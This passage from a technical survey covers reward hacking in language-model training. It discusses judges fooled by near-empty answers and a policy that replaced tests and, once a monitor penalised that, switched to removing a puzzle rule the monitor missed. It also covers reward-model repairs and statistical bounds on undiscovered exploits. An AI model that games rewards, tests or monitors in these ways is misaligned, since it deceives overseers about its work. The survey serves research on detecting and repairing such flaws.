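Even when all three claims hold, the feature the tester names may be a special case of a broader flaw. In the search for natural flaws described earlier, a candidate flaw involving uncited quotations turned out to be part of a wider preference for invented details. The tester can also name a feature too broadly. The table shows how often three of the judges in Zhao and colleagues' study accepted some of the near-empty responses as answers to AIME mathematics competition problems.

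| Response | Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (blank space) | 95.1% | 17.9% | 50.5% |
| : | 94.0% | 49.3% | 5.7% |
| Thought process: | 91.1% | 82.3% | 87.0% |
| Let's solve this problem step by step. | 61.0% | 76.7% | 4.0% |
| Solution | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.1% |
| Respuesta (given as Spanish for "solution") | 89.8% | 27.7% | 0.0% |

The description "accepts near-empty answers" fits Llama3-70B well. For Qwen2.5-72B, "accepts English phrases that introduce a solution" fits better, at least on these problems. On grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a blank space 89.0% of the time, so the phrases hardly mattered there. Both descriptions are too broad for General-Verifier, a model trained specifically to check answers, because it accepted "Thought process:" but almost never "Solution".

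Changing the judge's input can reveal more about the flaw than trying further phrases. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate fell from 54.0% to zero on AIME problems and from 87.6% to zero on grade-school problems. On general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. The judge may sometimes have checked whether the reference answered the question and ignored the response, which would explain the mathematics results. If so, the flaw has little to do with the wording of the phrases that exposed it.

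The same output can also come from different flaws. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the policy trained against the Qwen process reward model settled on almost the same sentence about solving the problem step by step. That reward model checks each step for errors and had no reference answer. A tester who saw only the two policies' outputs would probably describe both flaws the same way, although they may need different repairs.

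He and colleagues asked an LLM judge to rate, from 0 to 2, whether proposed features were too broad or too narrow. For FsfairX, GPT-4o's proposals averaged 1.37 and the best trained explainer's averaged 1.65. But the judge saw only the two responses that led to each proposal, so it could assess whether the description fit those responses but not whether the reward model rewards the feature in others.

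To find out how far a flaw extends, a tester can use the reward model to score outputs with similar features. In the goblin case, the tester would replace "goblin" with another creature, with an object, and with a metaphor that has no creature in it. OpenAI's search of the training data for GPT-5.5 suggests that the flaw extended to several other creatures but not to all animals. The search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used as verbal tics, but most of the mentions of frogs were legitimate.

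## What appears after the known flaws are repaired?

Suppose a tester traces ten exploits to features that the reward model rewards, and a developer repairs all ten flaws. If those were the only flaws optimization could reach, a second run against the repaired reward model should find no exploits. If it does find some, the first list may have been incomplete, or the repair may have introduced a new flaw.

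### Retraining a reward model on its own exploits

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a language model that acts as a counsellor. The policy, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, read a conversation with a patient and wrote the next reply. The reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgements. The stand-in for the true reward was MindEval, a benchmark in which the policy counsels simulated patients and an LLM judge rates the conversations from 1 to 6.

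They first trained the policy for 200 steps on the reward model's score alone. The score kept rising, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start.

In another run, they listed exploits during training and penalized them. Every five steps, a language model read 32 replies with their scores and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. An LLM judge then checked every new reply for the habits on the list, and each match cost half a point:

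$$r_t(x,y)=r(x,y)-0.5\sum_{j} h_j(x,y),$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise. With the penalties, the MindEval rating peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The model that proposed the penalties also judged MindEval, but two other judges gave similar results.

The list of habits from this run reached 20 entries, six of them added after step 150, so it was still growing when training stopped. Some of the growth was repetition. Five entries describe unrequested explanations of why a technique works or why a symptom matters, and counting near-duplicates once leaves about 13 habits.

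Baldo and colleagues then used the list to repair the reward model. They paired replies to the same prompt, marking a reply with none of the habits as preferred over a reply with at least one. The preferred reply also had to be in the top quarter of the original reward model's scores. They added about 15,000 such pairs to the original data and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the test set hardly changed, going from 78.48% to 78.61%.

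Training against the retrained reward model produced curves of the same shape as before. The reward model's score kept climbing, while the MindEval rating rose and then fell.

### How different was the second list?

A run against the retrained reward model, with penalties, produced a list of 15 habits. Baldo and colleagues describe these as mostly different from the first 20, but the descriptions overlap more than that suggests. The table compares the 15 habits with the first list and with a list of 13 from a separate run. That run used the original reward model, but the policy wrote up to four replies in each conversation instead of one.

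| Habit found after retraining | In the first list? | In the multi-reply list? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking several questions at once (2 entries) | yes | yes |
| Restating the patient's words before a question (2 entries) | yes | yes |
| Explaining the clinical reasons for a topic | yes | no |
| Offering answer options inside a question | similar | yes |
| Reading more into the patient's words than they said (2 entries) | similar | similar |
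| Elaborate hypothetical scenarios | similar | no |
| Prescribing a detailed plan of action | similar | similar |
| Praising the patient's insight | no | yes |
| Generic closing phrases | no | similar |
| Closings of a word or two, such as "Night." | no | no |
| Asking about the effects of an activity the patient has not yet tried | no | no |
| Abstract questions about inner experience | no | no |

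Five of the 15 entries clearly match entries in the first list, and one has the same title. Another five are similar to entries in that list, and the remaining five have no counterpart.

The repeated entries suggest that retraining did not fully repair the flaws it targeted. Baldo and colleagues did not use matched pairs to check whether the retrained reward model still gave extra points for the old habits. The stable test accuracy doesn't settle this, because the test set may contain few pairs that differ mainly in these habits. The old flaws may therefore have caused part of the second decline. The procedure for listing habits also changed, because the second run used a corrected filter for proposals.

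### Masked, created or reached by another route

Even when a new exploit really does differ from the old ones, there are three ways to explain it:

- The flaw was there before the repair, but an easier exploit masked it.
- The repair created the flaw.
- The second run happened to take another route, and could have found the same flaw without any repair.

To help tell them apart, the tester can use the original reward model to score matched pairs with and without the new exploit, and can repeat the original search several times without the repair.

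| Explanation | Does the original reward model reward the exploit? | Do repeat runs against it find the exploit? |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | yes | rarely or never |
| Created | no | no |
| Another route | yes | in some runs |

A repair can also strengthen a weak flaw, so an exploit that earned a small bonus from the original reward model may earn a large one from the repaired model.

Baldo and colleagues did not repeat the single-reply run against the original reward model. The closest substitute is the multi-reply run, which produced praise for the patient's insight and a formulaic closing question. These habits can evidently appear without a repair. But the change in format could have caused them, so the run cannot show how much two identical searches would differ.

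The very short closings look more like a product of the repair. Most of the 20 original penalties apply to some form of padding, so the preferred replies in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on those pairs could have learned that shorter is better. The choice of preferred replies could also have strengthened flaws that nobody had listed. If the original reward model gave extra points for praise, replies in the top quarter of its scores would contain more praise than average, and the new data would label them as preferred.

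Baldo and colleagues had the judge look for the first 20 habits in replies from the policy trained without penalties. Those replies showed more than four of the habits on average, almost three times as many as at the start of training, so these habits did not depend on the penalties. The researchers report no such check for the 15 habits found after retraining, though it would have taken little work and helped show whether those habits depended on the penalties.

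### Blocking the easiest exploit

The evidence for masking is clearer when researchers know all the main loopholes in advance. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used Countdown-Code, the number puzzle in which a model can cheat by editing the files. They started from a version of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on Khalifa and colleagues' mixture of honest solutions and hacks. In 2.0% of its responses, this model replaced the test with one that always passed. It removed the rule that each number must be used once in 1.6%, and changed the problem to an easier one in 0.8%. The monitor recognised only replaced tests.

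Without a penalty, the policy learned to replace the test in most responses. With a penalty for every response the monitor flagged, it stopped replacing tests but removed the rule about numbers in about 26% of responses. Penalties of other sizes had similar effects. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that the policy no longer hacked.

Removing the rule had earned full reward from the start, so the penalty did not create this loophole. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Ward and colleagues ran the unpenalized training three times, although two of the runs collapsed. They also trained eight policies with their own method, GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn from a response. These policies learned to replace tests during training, but the hacks that the monitor missed did not spread.

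One hack can mask another because GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose 90% of the responses in a group earn a reward of 1, mostly by replacing the test, and the rest earn 0. A response that removes the rule also earns 1, so its advantage is $(1-0.9)/0.3\approx0.33$. If a penalty cancels the reward for replaced tests and only 10% of responses still earn 1, the same response's advantage rises to $(1-0.1)/0.3=3$, so it gets nine times as much reinforcement.

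Sometimes the remaining exploit is visible before the repair. In one of six smaller experiments, a 135-million-parameter model answered questions about objects and earned extra reward for using "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" when the question was about colour. The monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". Without a penalty, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty, it used "indeed" consistently. A tester who read the unpenalized outputs could have listed both words.

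Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties would fail, so their results show that masking can happen but not how often.

The simulated regulations in SocioHack, described earlier, went through many cycles of search and repair. After the first loopholes were patched, the search with reinforcement learning found others that matched more of the historical amendments. The patches cannot have created these later loopholes, because the amendments closed loopholes in the original regulations.

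But best-of-n found almost as many flaws with the same number of attempts and no patches, so finding many of the later flaws may have required only more attempts, not the removal of an easier exploit.

### Shorter answers and more confidence

A repair can also change a feature that the developer is not watching. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. To counter length bias, they subtracted a penalty from the score,

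$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. They trained four policies at each of three settings of $\lambda$: 0, 4 and 8.

As the penalty increased, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and the test detected no change in sycophancy.

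This experiment includes four repeat runs without the penalty, all from the same starting policy and reward model. On average, the resulting policies' confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the starting level. The penalty therefore caused the changes, but it is less clear whether it exposed an existing flaw or created a new one.

The reward model probably already favoured confidence. Fein and colleagues tested it and four others, and all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". The length penalty also discourages hedging by itself. At $\lambda=8$, a ten-token hedge lowers the score by 0.8 points, even if the reward model scores confident and hedged answers equally. Repeating the experiment with such a reward model would separate the two effects. Some of the loss of accuracy may also come from brevity rather than overconfidence.

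Lamparth and colleagues use a simple model to show how a repair can unmask a flaw without altering it. Suppose the reward is the sum of three features: length, confidence and quality. In the starting policy, each is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is unrelated to quality. If $\rho$ is the correlation between length and confidence and $\tau$ is the price of KL divergence, optimization raises average confidence by

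$$\frac{1+\rho}{\tau}\ \text{ before the repair, and }\ \frac{1}{\tau}\ \text{ after removing length from the reward.}$$

If longer answers tend to be less confident, with $\rho=-0.5$ and $\tau=1$, confidence rises by half a standard deviation before the repair and by a full standard deviation after it. The reward for confidence is the same in both cases, but before the repair the length reward also made answers longer, and so more hedged.

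The correlation is a property of the starting policy, so the same repair can work for one policy and fail for another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that nobody can tell from any score computed on a fixed set of responses whether the repair will work, even if they know the true reward of every response. They construct four starting policies with the same reward model, repair and test scores. The repair raises the true reward for two of them and lowers it for the other two, and within each pair it also shifts another shortcut feature for one policy but not the other. The proof requires the test responses to come from a different distribution than the starting policy's outputs, as they normally do in reward model benchmarks.

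The test accuracy that Baldo and colleagues reported therefore could not have shown whether their repair would still work under optimization. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the repaired reward model from at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published works on such repairs, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported that the repair led to a better policy after optimization, but they did not track length, confidence or sycophancy.

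### Repairs that overcorrected and repairs that held up

Some repairs seem to create a flaw. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. When they pooled responses to all the AlpacaEval prompts, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n chooses between responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3.6 points.

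Fein and colleagues found a similar reversal in reward models whose developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers. Several of these models penalized verbosity so much that they often ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An older model, based on DeBERTa, had the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to overcorrection, though the models differ in other ways. Comparing the same model trained with and without the curation would provide stronger evidence.

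Their own repair held up better. They took the reward model's internal activations for verbose and concise versions of correct answers and found the average difference between the two. Scaled to unit length, this difference gives a direction $p$. The repaired model computes its score from

$$h'=h-(p^\top h)\,p$$

instead of the original activation $h$, so that movement along this direction no longer affects the score. This needs no retraining, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

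They then tested the repair with best-of-64 on prompts not used to build it. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the correlation between score and length within prompts fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-adjusted quality of the selected responses improved for four of the five reward models. On grade-school mathematics, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

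So a targeted repair can survive some optimization. But best-of-64 sampling moves the output distribution at most about 3.2 nats from the starting policy, and it cannot build up an exploit in small steps. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against the repaired models, and their best-of-64 results do not show whether confidence or sycophancy changed.

The same method did not work for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they otherwise ranked the right answer highest. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without making the models less likely to favour correct suggestions, or causing other problems. A tester may therefore find a flaw again after a repair because nobody yet knows how to remove it without side effects.

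## What does a search that finds nothing say about rare flaws?

Suppose a developer repairs a reward model and the next search ends without an exploit. How reassuring this is depends on the search's power, the probability that it would have found a flaw if there was one. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that the reward model has a particular flaw. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(F\mid\text{clean})}{P(\text{not }F\mid\text{clean})}=\frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not }F)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{clean}\mid F)}{P(\text{clean}\mid\text{not }F)}.$$

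If no other flaw is possible and the search never raises a false alarm, the last denominator is 1, and a clean result multiplies the odds of the flaw by one minus the power. A clean result from a search with 60% power therefore cuts the odds to 40% of what they were. A tester who initially gave the flaw a 50% probability should now give it 29%, and one who began at 90% should still give it 78%.

Recall on planted flaws can estimate a search's power, its chance of finding a flaw that exists, but power differs between flaws. In the toy example, 1,000 samples have a 63% chance of containing self-praise and almost no chance of containing triple spaces. If the search finds neither flaw, the probability of the self-praise flaw therefore falls from 50% to 27%, while that of the triple-space flaw stays at 50%.

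Repeating a search that found nothing helps only if the repeat could find flaws the first run missed. If two independent searches with 60% power both find nothing, the odds of a flaw fall to 16% of what they were. But a search may have 60% power because it always finds six kinds of flaw out of ten and never finds the other four. After one clean result, only those four kinds remain possible, and further runs of the same search leave the odds unchanged. A different search method would then be more useful.

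### Zero exploits in n outputs

A tester can also ask how often a policy's outputs contain an exploit. If the exploit rate is $p$, $n$ independent outputs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is about 5% when $p = 3/n$. A tester who finds no exploit in $n$ outputs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can conclude, with the same confidence, only that its rate is below about 3%.

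After 10,000 clean outputs, the 95% upper limit on the exploit rate is 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to 30,000 exploits in $10^8$ outputs, and lowering the limit to one exploit in $10^8$ would take 300 million clean outputs. The 95% means that if the true rate were $3/n$ or higher, a sample of $n$ outputs would be clean at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below $3/n$ need not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

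*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should state such beliefs openly as a prior distribution. Priors meant to express ignorance can give different estimates. After 10,000 clean outputs, a uniform prior over all rates gives an expected rate of about 1 in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. The paper also warns that using upper limits to be cautious can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose reward model A produced no exploits in 10,000 outputs and B produced 10 in 100,000. The upper limits are 0.03% for A and about 0.017% for B, so a tester who picks the model with the lower limit will choose B, which has known exploits, even if there were good reasons to expect A to have none.

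The rule of three also assumes that the tested outputs come from the same distribution as the outputs the tester cares about. The limit therefore applies to one policy, with one source of prompts and one set of sampling settings. If training changes the policy, applying the limit to the changed policy requires a further argument.

The outputs must also be independent, and *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that this is not always true of language models. Suppose the 10,000 outputs are 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, and 1% of all prompts produce the exploit every time. There is a 37% chance that the 100 prompts include none that produce the exploit, however many responses the tester samples for each. For exploits that depend on the prompt in this way, the effective sample size is 100, so the limit is 3%.

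Spreading a fixed number of samples over more prompts leaves fewer for each. If a prompt produces an exploit in 10% of responses, ten samples have a 35% chance of showing none. If it does so in 0.1% of responses, the chance is 99%. When neither prompt produces an exploit in ten samples, the test can't distinguish them. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes learning from the first round which kinds of prompt tend to produce failures, then drawing more samples from the most similar prompts among those that haven't yet failed.

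### Judges that miss exploits

At these sample sizes, an automatic judge usually has to read the outputs. If it recognises only a share $s$ of the exploits, a clean result limits the rate of recognisable exploits, $sp$, to $3/n$. The limit on the full rate is then

$$p<\frac{3}{sn}.$$

A judge that misses half the exploits therefore doubles the upper limit on the exploit rate. After 10,000 outputs with no exploits found, the limit is 6 in 10,000, or up to 60,000 exploits in $10^8$ outputs.

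The tester has to estimate $s$, for instance by giving the judge outputs with known exploits. If the judge recognises 45 of 50, the estimate is 90%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 80%. Using 80% gives a limit of $3.75/n$. Since each step can go wrong 5% of the time, the combined confidence is about 90%.

The problem is worse if the judge always misses one type of exploit, because then $s=0$ for that type and no number of outputs gives a limit on its rate. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a test of AI agents, found that when its LLM judge and its rule-based checks disagreed, the LLM judge had typically rated a task safe although the checks had detected a harmful change, such as a leaked document. These misses were concentrated in tasks involving security and credentials.

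An LLM judge may also share the reward model's errors. If it does, an estimate of $s$ based on exploits that people noticed without help is likely to be too high.

### Exploit types seen only once

Often a search finds several exploits, and the tester wants to know whether others remain. The Good–Turing estimate answers a version of this question. Sort the exploits found in $n$ outputs into types, and let $f_1$ be the number of types that occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next output shows a type not yet seen is

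$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

If five types occurred once each in 2,000 outputs, the estimate is 0.25%, or one new type in about 400 outputs.

To see why this works, imagine picking one of the 2,000 outputs at random and treating it as the next one. Its exploit would be new if none of the other 1,999 outputs showed the same type, which is true of five outputs. More formally, let type $i$ occur in a share $p_i$ of outputs, with at most one type in each output. Then

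$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1},\qquad \mathbb{E}[U]=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n,$$

where $U$ is the true probability of a new type. The two sums differ only by one factor of $1-p_i$ in each term, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most $1/n$.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose using the estimate as an upper bound when deciding whether to release software, but it is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 reports averaged 29.3% and the true probability averaged 27.7%, yet the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. With 50 reports, it was at least as high in 57% of samples. A tester who wants 95% confidence has to add a margin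 to the estimate.

The margin can be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a guarantee that holds for any distribution of types. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 2,000 outputs and 95% confidence, this margin is about 11 percentage points, which makes an estimate of 0.25% almost meaningless. Reducing it to 0.25 points would take about four million outputs. The usual error is much smaller than this worst case. If the number of types seen once follows a Poisson distribution, observing five is compatible with an expected number between 1.6 and 11.7, or 0.08% to 0.58%.

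The estimate is zero if every type found occurred at least twice, but there may still be types the search missed. By the rule of three, any single type that the tester named in advance and did not see could still occur in up to 0.15% of outputs.

The result also depends on what counts as one type. If three of the five rare exploits are differently worded boasts, a tester could count them as one type, self-praise, which would lower the estimate to at most 0.1%. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) grouped short units of text by how many words they shared. With a strict standard for similarity, nearly every unit was its own type, so the chance of a new one stayed near 100%. With a looser standard, the same data gave finite totals, from about 191 types on one benchmark to about 550 on another. A tester should therefore define a type before looking at the counts.

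One example of a type may not be enough to repair it either, because tracing an exploit to a feature usually takes several. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which is about sensor systems rather than language models, extends the estimate to the probability of meeting a type that has appeared fewer than a chosen number of times.

### Residual risk in fuzz testing

Software testers use the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows from ecology and treats testing as the discovery of species. Each path an input can take through the code is a species, and a path that ends in a crash counts as a separate species.

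He ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, and 447 paths had occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore $447/63{,}600{,}000$, or about $7\times10^{-6}$. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about $8\times10^{-7}$. The first input to cause a crash would also take a new path, so the chance that the next input causes the first crash cannot exceed the chance that it takes a new path.

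A tester of reward models could apply the species method by grouping high-scoring outputs by behaviour, whether harmful or not. If the outputs are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter upper limit on the exploit rate than the species method when more than three behaviours have occurred only once. With AFL's 63.6 million inputs, the rule of three's limit would have been about $5\times10^{-8}$. But the rule of three needs a judge that can recognise an exploit, while the species method only needs software that can tell behaviours apart, so that a person can then read an example of each.

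The limit covers only what the search can produce. Böhme points out that his claims hold only for inputs that the fuzzer AFL can generate. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the residual risk as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the tester missed, provided that the attacker has neither more resources nor a more efficient fuzzer than the tester. A long training run against a reward model may well violate that condition by searching more efficiently than the test before it.

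### Searches that change as they go

AFL keeps inputs that reached new paths and modifies them to make further inputs. One discovery therefore makes others more likely, so the inputs were not independent draws. Ten minutes into the run, tests had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted 71.7% coverage after 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3%.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unchanging searches substantially underestimate the remaining risk in adaptive ones, because the chance of finding a given error increases during an adaptive search. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might have needed to search for orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

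Reinforcement learning is adaptive in the same way, because it makes each rewarded behaviour more common before drawing the next batch. Suppose a training run produces 100 outputs at each of 100 steps and none contains an exploit. The 10,000 outputs put an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the exploit rate averaged over the run. But only 100 of them came from the final policy, so its rate could be as high as 3%, and even that limit would not apply if training continued. In the experiments with planted flaws, self-praise took more than 450 steps to become common. To test the final policy, a tester should stop training and draw fresh samples from it.

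The estimate can also be too high when one test reveals many new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. The hundredth run of a program enters a long section of code for the first time, which leaves 1,021 parts of the code that have been reached only once. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that reached a part no other run did. There are only three, so the estimate is 3%. On real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the usual estimate's. Outputs of language models can also combine several exploits. If the five types seen once came from only two outputs, the estimated chance that another output shows something new is 0.1%, not 0.25%.

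Stopping rules can cause errors even if the policy never changes. A tester who recalculates the estimate after every output and stops when it first falls below 0.1% will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a bound on the probability of unseen failures that stays valid however often the tester checks it. An earlier application of Good–Turing to AI testing required a sample size fixed in advance.

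### Measuring rates too low to sample

Counting exploits cannot show which of two policies produces them less often if neither policy's sample contains any. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for a model before and after fine-tuning. Two thousand outputs from each version typically contained no failures, so the rule of three puts both failure rates below 0.15% but cannot show whether fine-tuning made failures rarer.

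One way around this is importance sampling, which draws outputs from a different policy $q$ that exploits the flaw more often and then corrects for the difference:

$$p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[\,y\text{ has the exploit}\,]\;\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose $q$ uses triple spaces in half its outputs, and those outputs are on average $2\times10^{-12}$ times as probable under the starting policy as under $q$. The starting policy then produces the exploit at a rate of $10^{-12}$, which is too low to measure by direct sampling. A policy trained against the flawed reward model could serve as $q$. But the estimate would miss any version of the exploit that $q$ never writes, and it could depend heavily on a few outputs with large ratios of starting-policy probability to $q$ probability.

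ALE instead makes failures more common by reversing the change that fine-tuning made to the model's logits, the numbers it converts into token probabilities. It then finds an amount of amplification at which failures are frequent enough to count but their rate has not begun to level off, and uses the failures sampled there to estimate the original rates. Both approaches require the tester to recognise the failure, so they can show how rare a known exploit is but cannot put an upper bound on the rate of unknown ones.

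### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, can be used to extrapolate from the prompts tested to a much larger number. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first measures how likely each prompt is to produce a particular behaviour. This probability can be tiny, but if the behaviour is a specific string, it can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

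For a prompt with probability $p_i$, they calculate the score

$$\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i),$$

which rises as the behaviour becomes more likely. They assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line:

$$\log P(\psi>s)\approx as+b,\qquad a<0.$$

Fitting a line to the ten highest scores and extending it gives an estimate for prompts too rare to appear in the test. If the line still holds for those prompts, $-\log p$ for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

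As a simplified example, suppose that among 1,000 prompts, the worst produces an exploit with probability $10^{-4}$ and the tenth worst with probability $10^{-6}$. A test with one response per prompt would almost certainly find no exploit. But from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1%, $-\log_{10}p$ falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its value. If each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by two thirds again, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have an exploit probability of about 0.2% ($-\log_{10}p \approx 2.67$), and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

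The worst prompt matters for reward models because training can reinforce an exploit only on prompts where the policy sometimes writes it. One kind of prompt may be enough for the habit to start, and it could then spread to others, as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins spread from its Nerdy personality.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

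The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining forecasts were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Average errors were smaller with larger tests, at 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude for 1,000 prompts.

Even if the highest probability of an exploit on any one prompt is low, the probability of at least one exploit across many prompts can be high. If each of 100,000 prompts has a $10^{-5}$ probability of producing an exploit and the policy answers each prompt once, the chance of at least one exploit is 63%.

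Later work has applied the same theory in other ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the risk from the other 70%, and reports that the predictions were reliable. The set contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries. If paraphrases of the same query fell on both sides of the split, this test was easier than predicting the risk from new queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate.

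### A separate cluster of exploits

Extrapolation fails if the worst prompts don't follow the trend of the ones the tester has seen. In the example with 1,000 prompts, suppose that 1 prompt in 20,000 contains a phrase that makes the policy write the exploit half the time. The test has a 95% chance of including no such prompt. The ten highest scores will then come from ordinary prompts, and the line may fit them perfectly. But 100,000 prompts will almost certainly include one with the phrase, so the true maximum is 50% instead of the forecast 1.7%.

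Hahm and colleagues' policy has planted habits for prompts containing "can you", which shows that such a trigger can exist. That phrase is common enough for a test to include it, but a rarer one could easily be absent. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the test set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. In their experiments, they also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source and extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude.

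A tester can fit separate lines for different languages, topics and formats, but only for groups that someone thinks to separate. Optimizing the prompts or the policy to produce the exploit can find a cluster that nobody knew about in advance. But Jones and colleagues note that an optimizer may find an exploit too rare to matter in use, or it may search in the wrong place or get stuck before reaching one that does matter.

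## Can any guarantee cover every output an optimizer might reach?

A test that finds no exploits puts an upper bound on the exploit rate of one policy on one source of prompts. A proof could cover more, including policies that nobody has trained yet. But several theorems show that no useful reward model is safe under unrestricted optimization. Existing guarantees hold only if the policy stays within a set distance of its starting point, and most weaken quickly as it moves away.

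### Why almost every reward model is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's average score from the reward model and $J(\pi)$ its average true reward. The reward model is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

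$$\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi).$$

A reward model is unhackable if a policy change that raises the reward it assigns can never lower the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomize freely, this happens only if the reward model ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

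Even a reward model that ranks every response correctly can be hackable. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Their true rewards are 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. A policy that always writes B has a true reward of 0.6 and a score of 0.4. A policy that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers the true reward.

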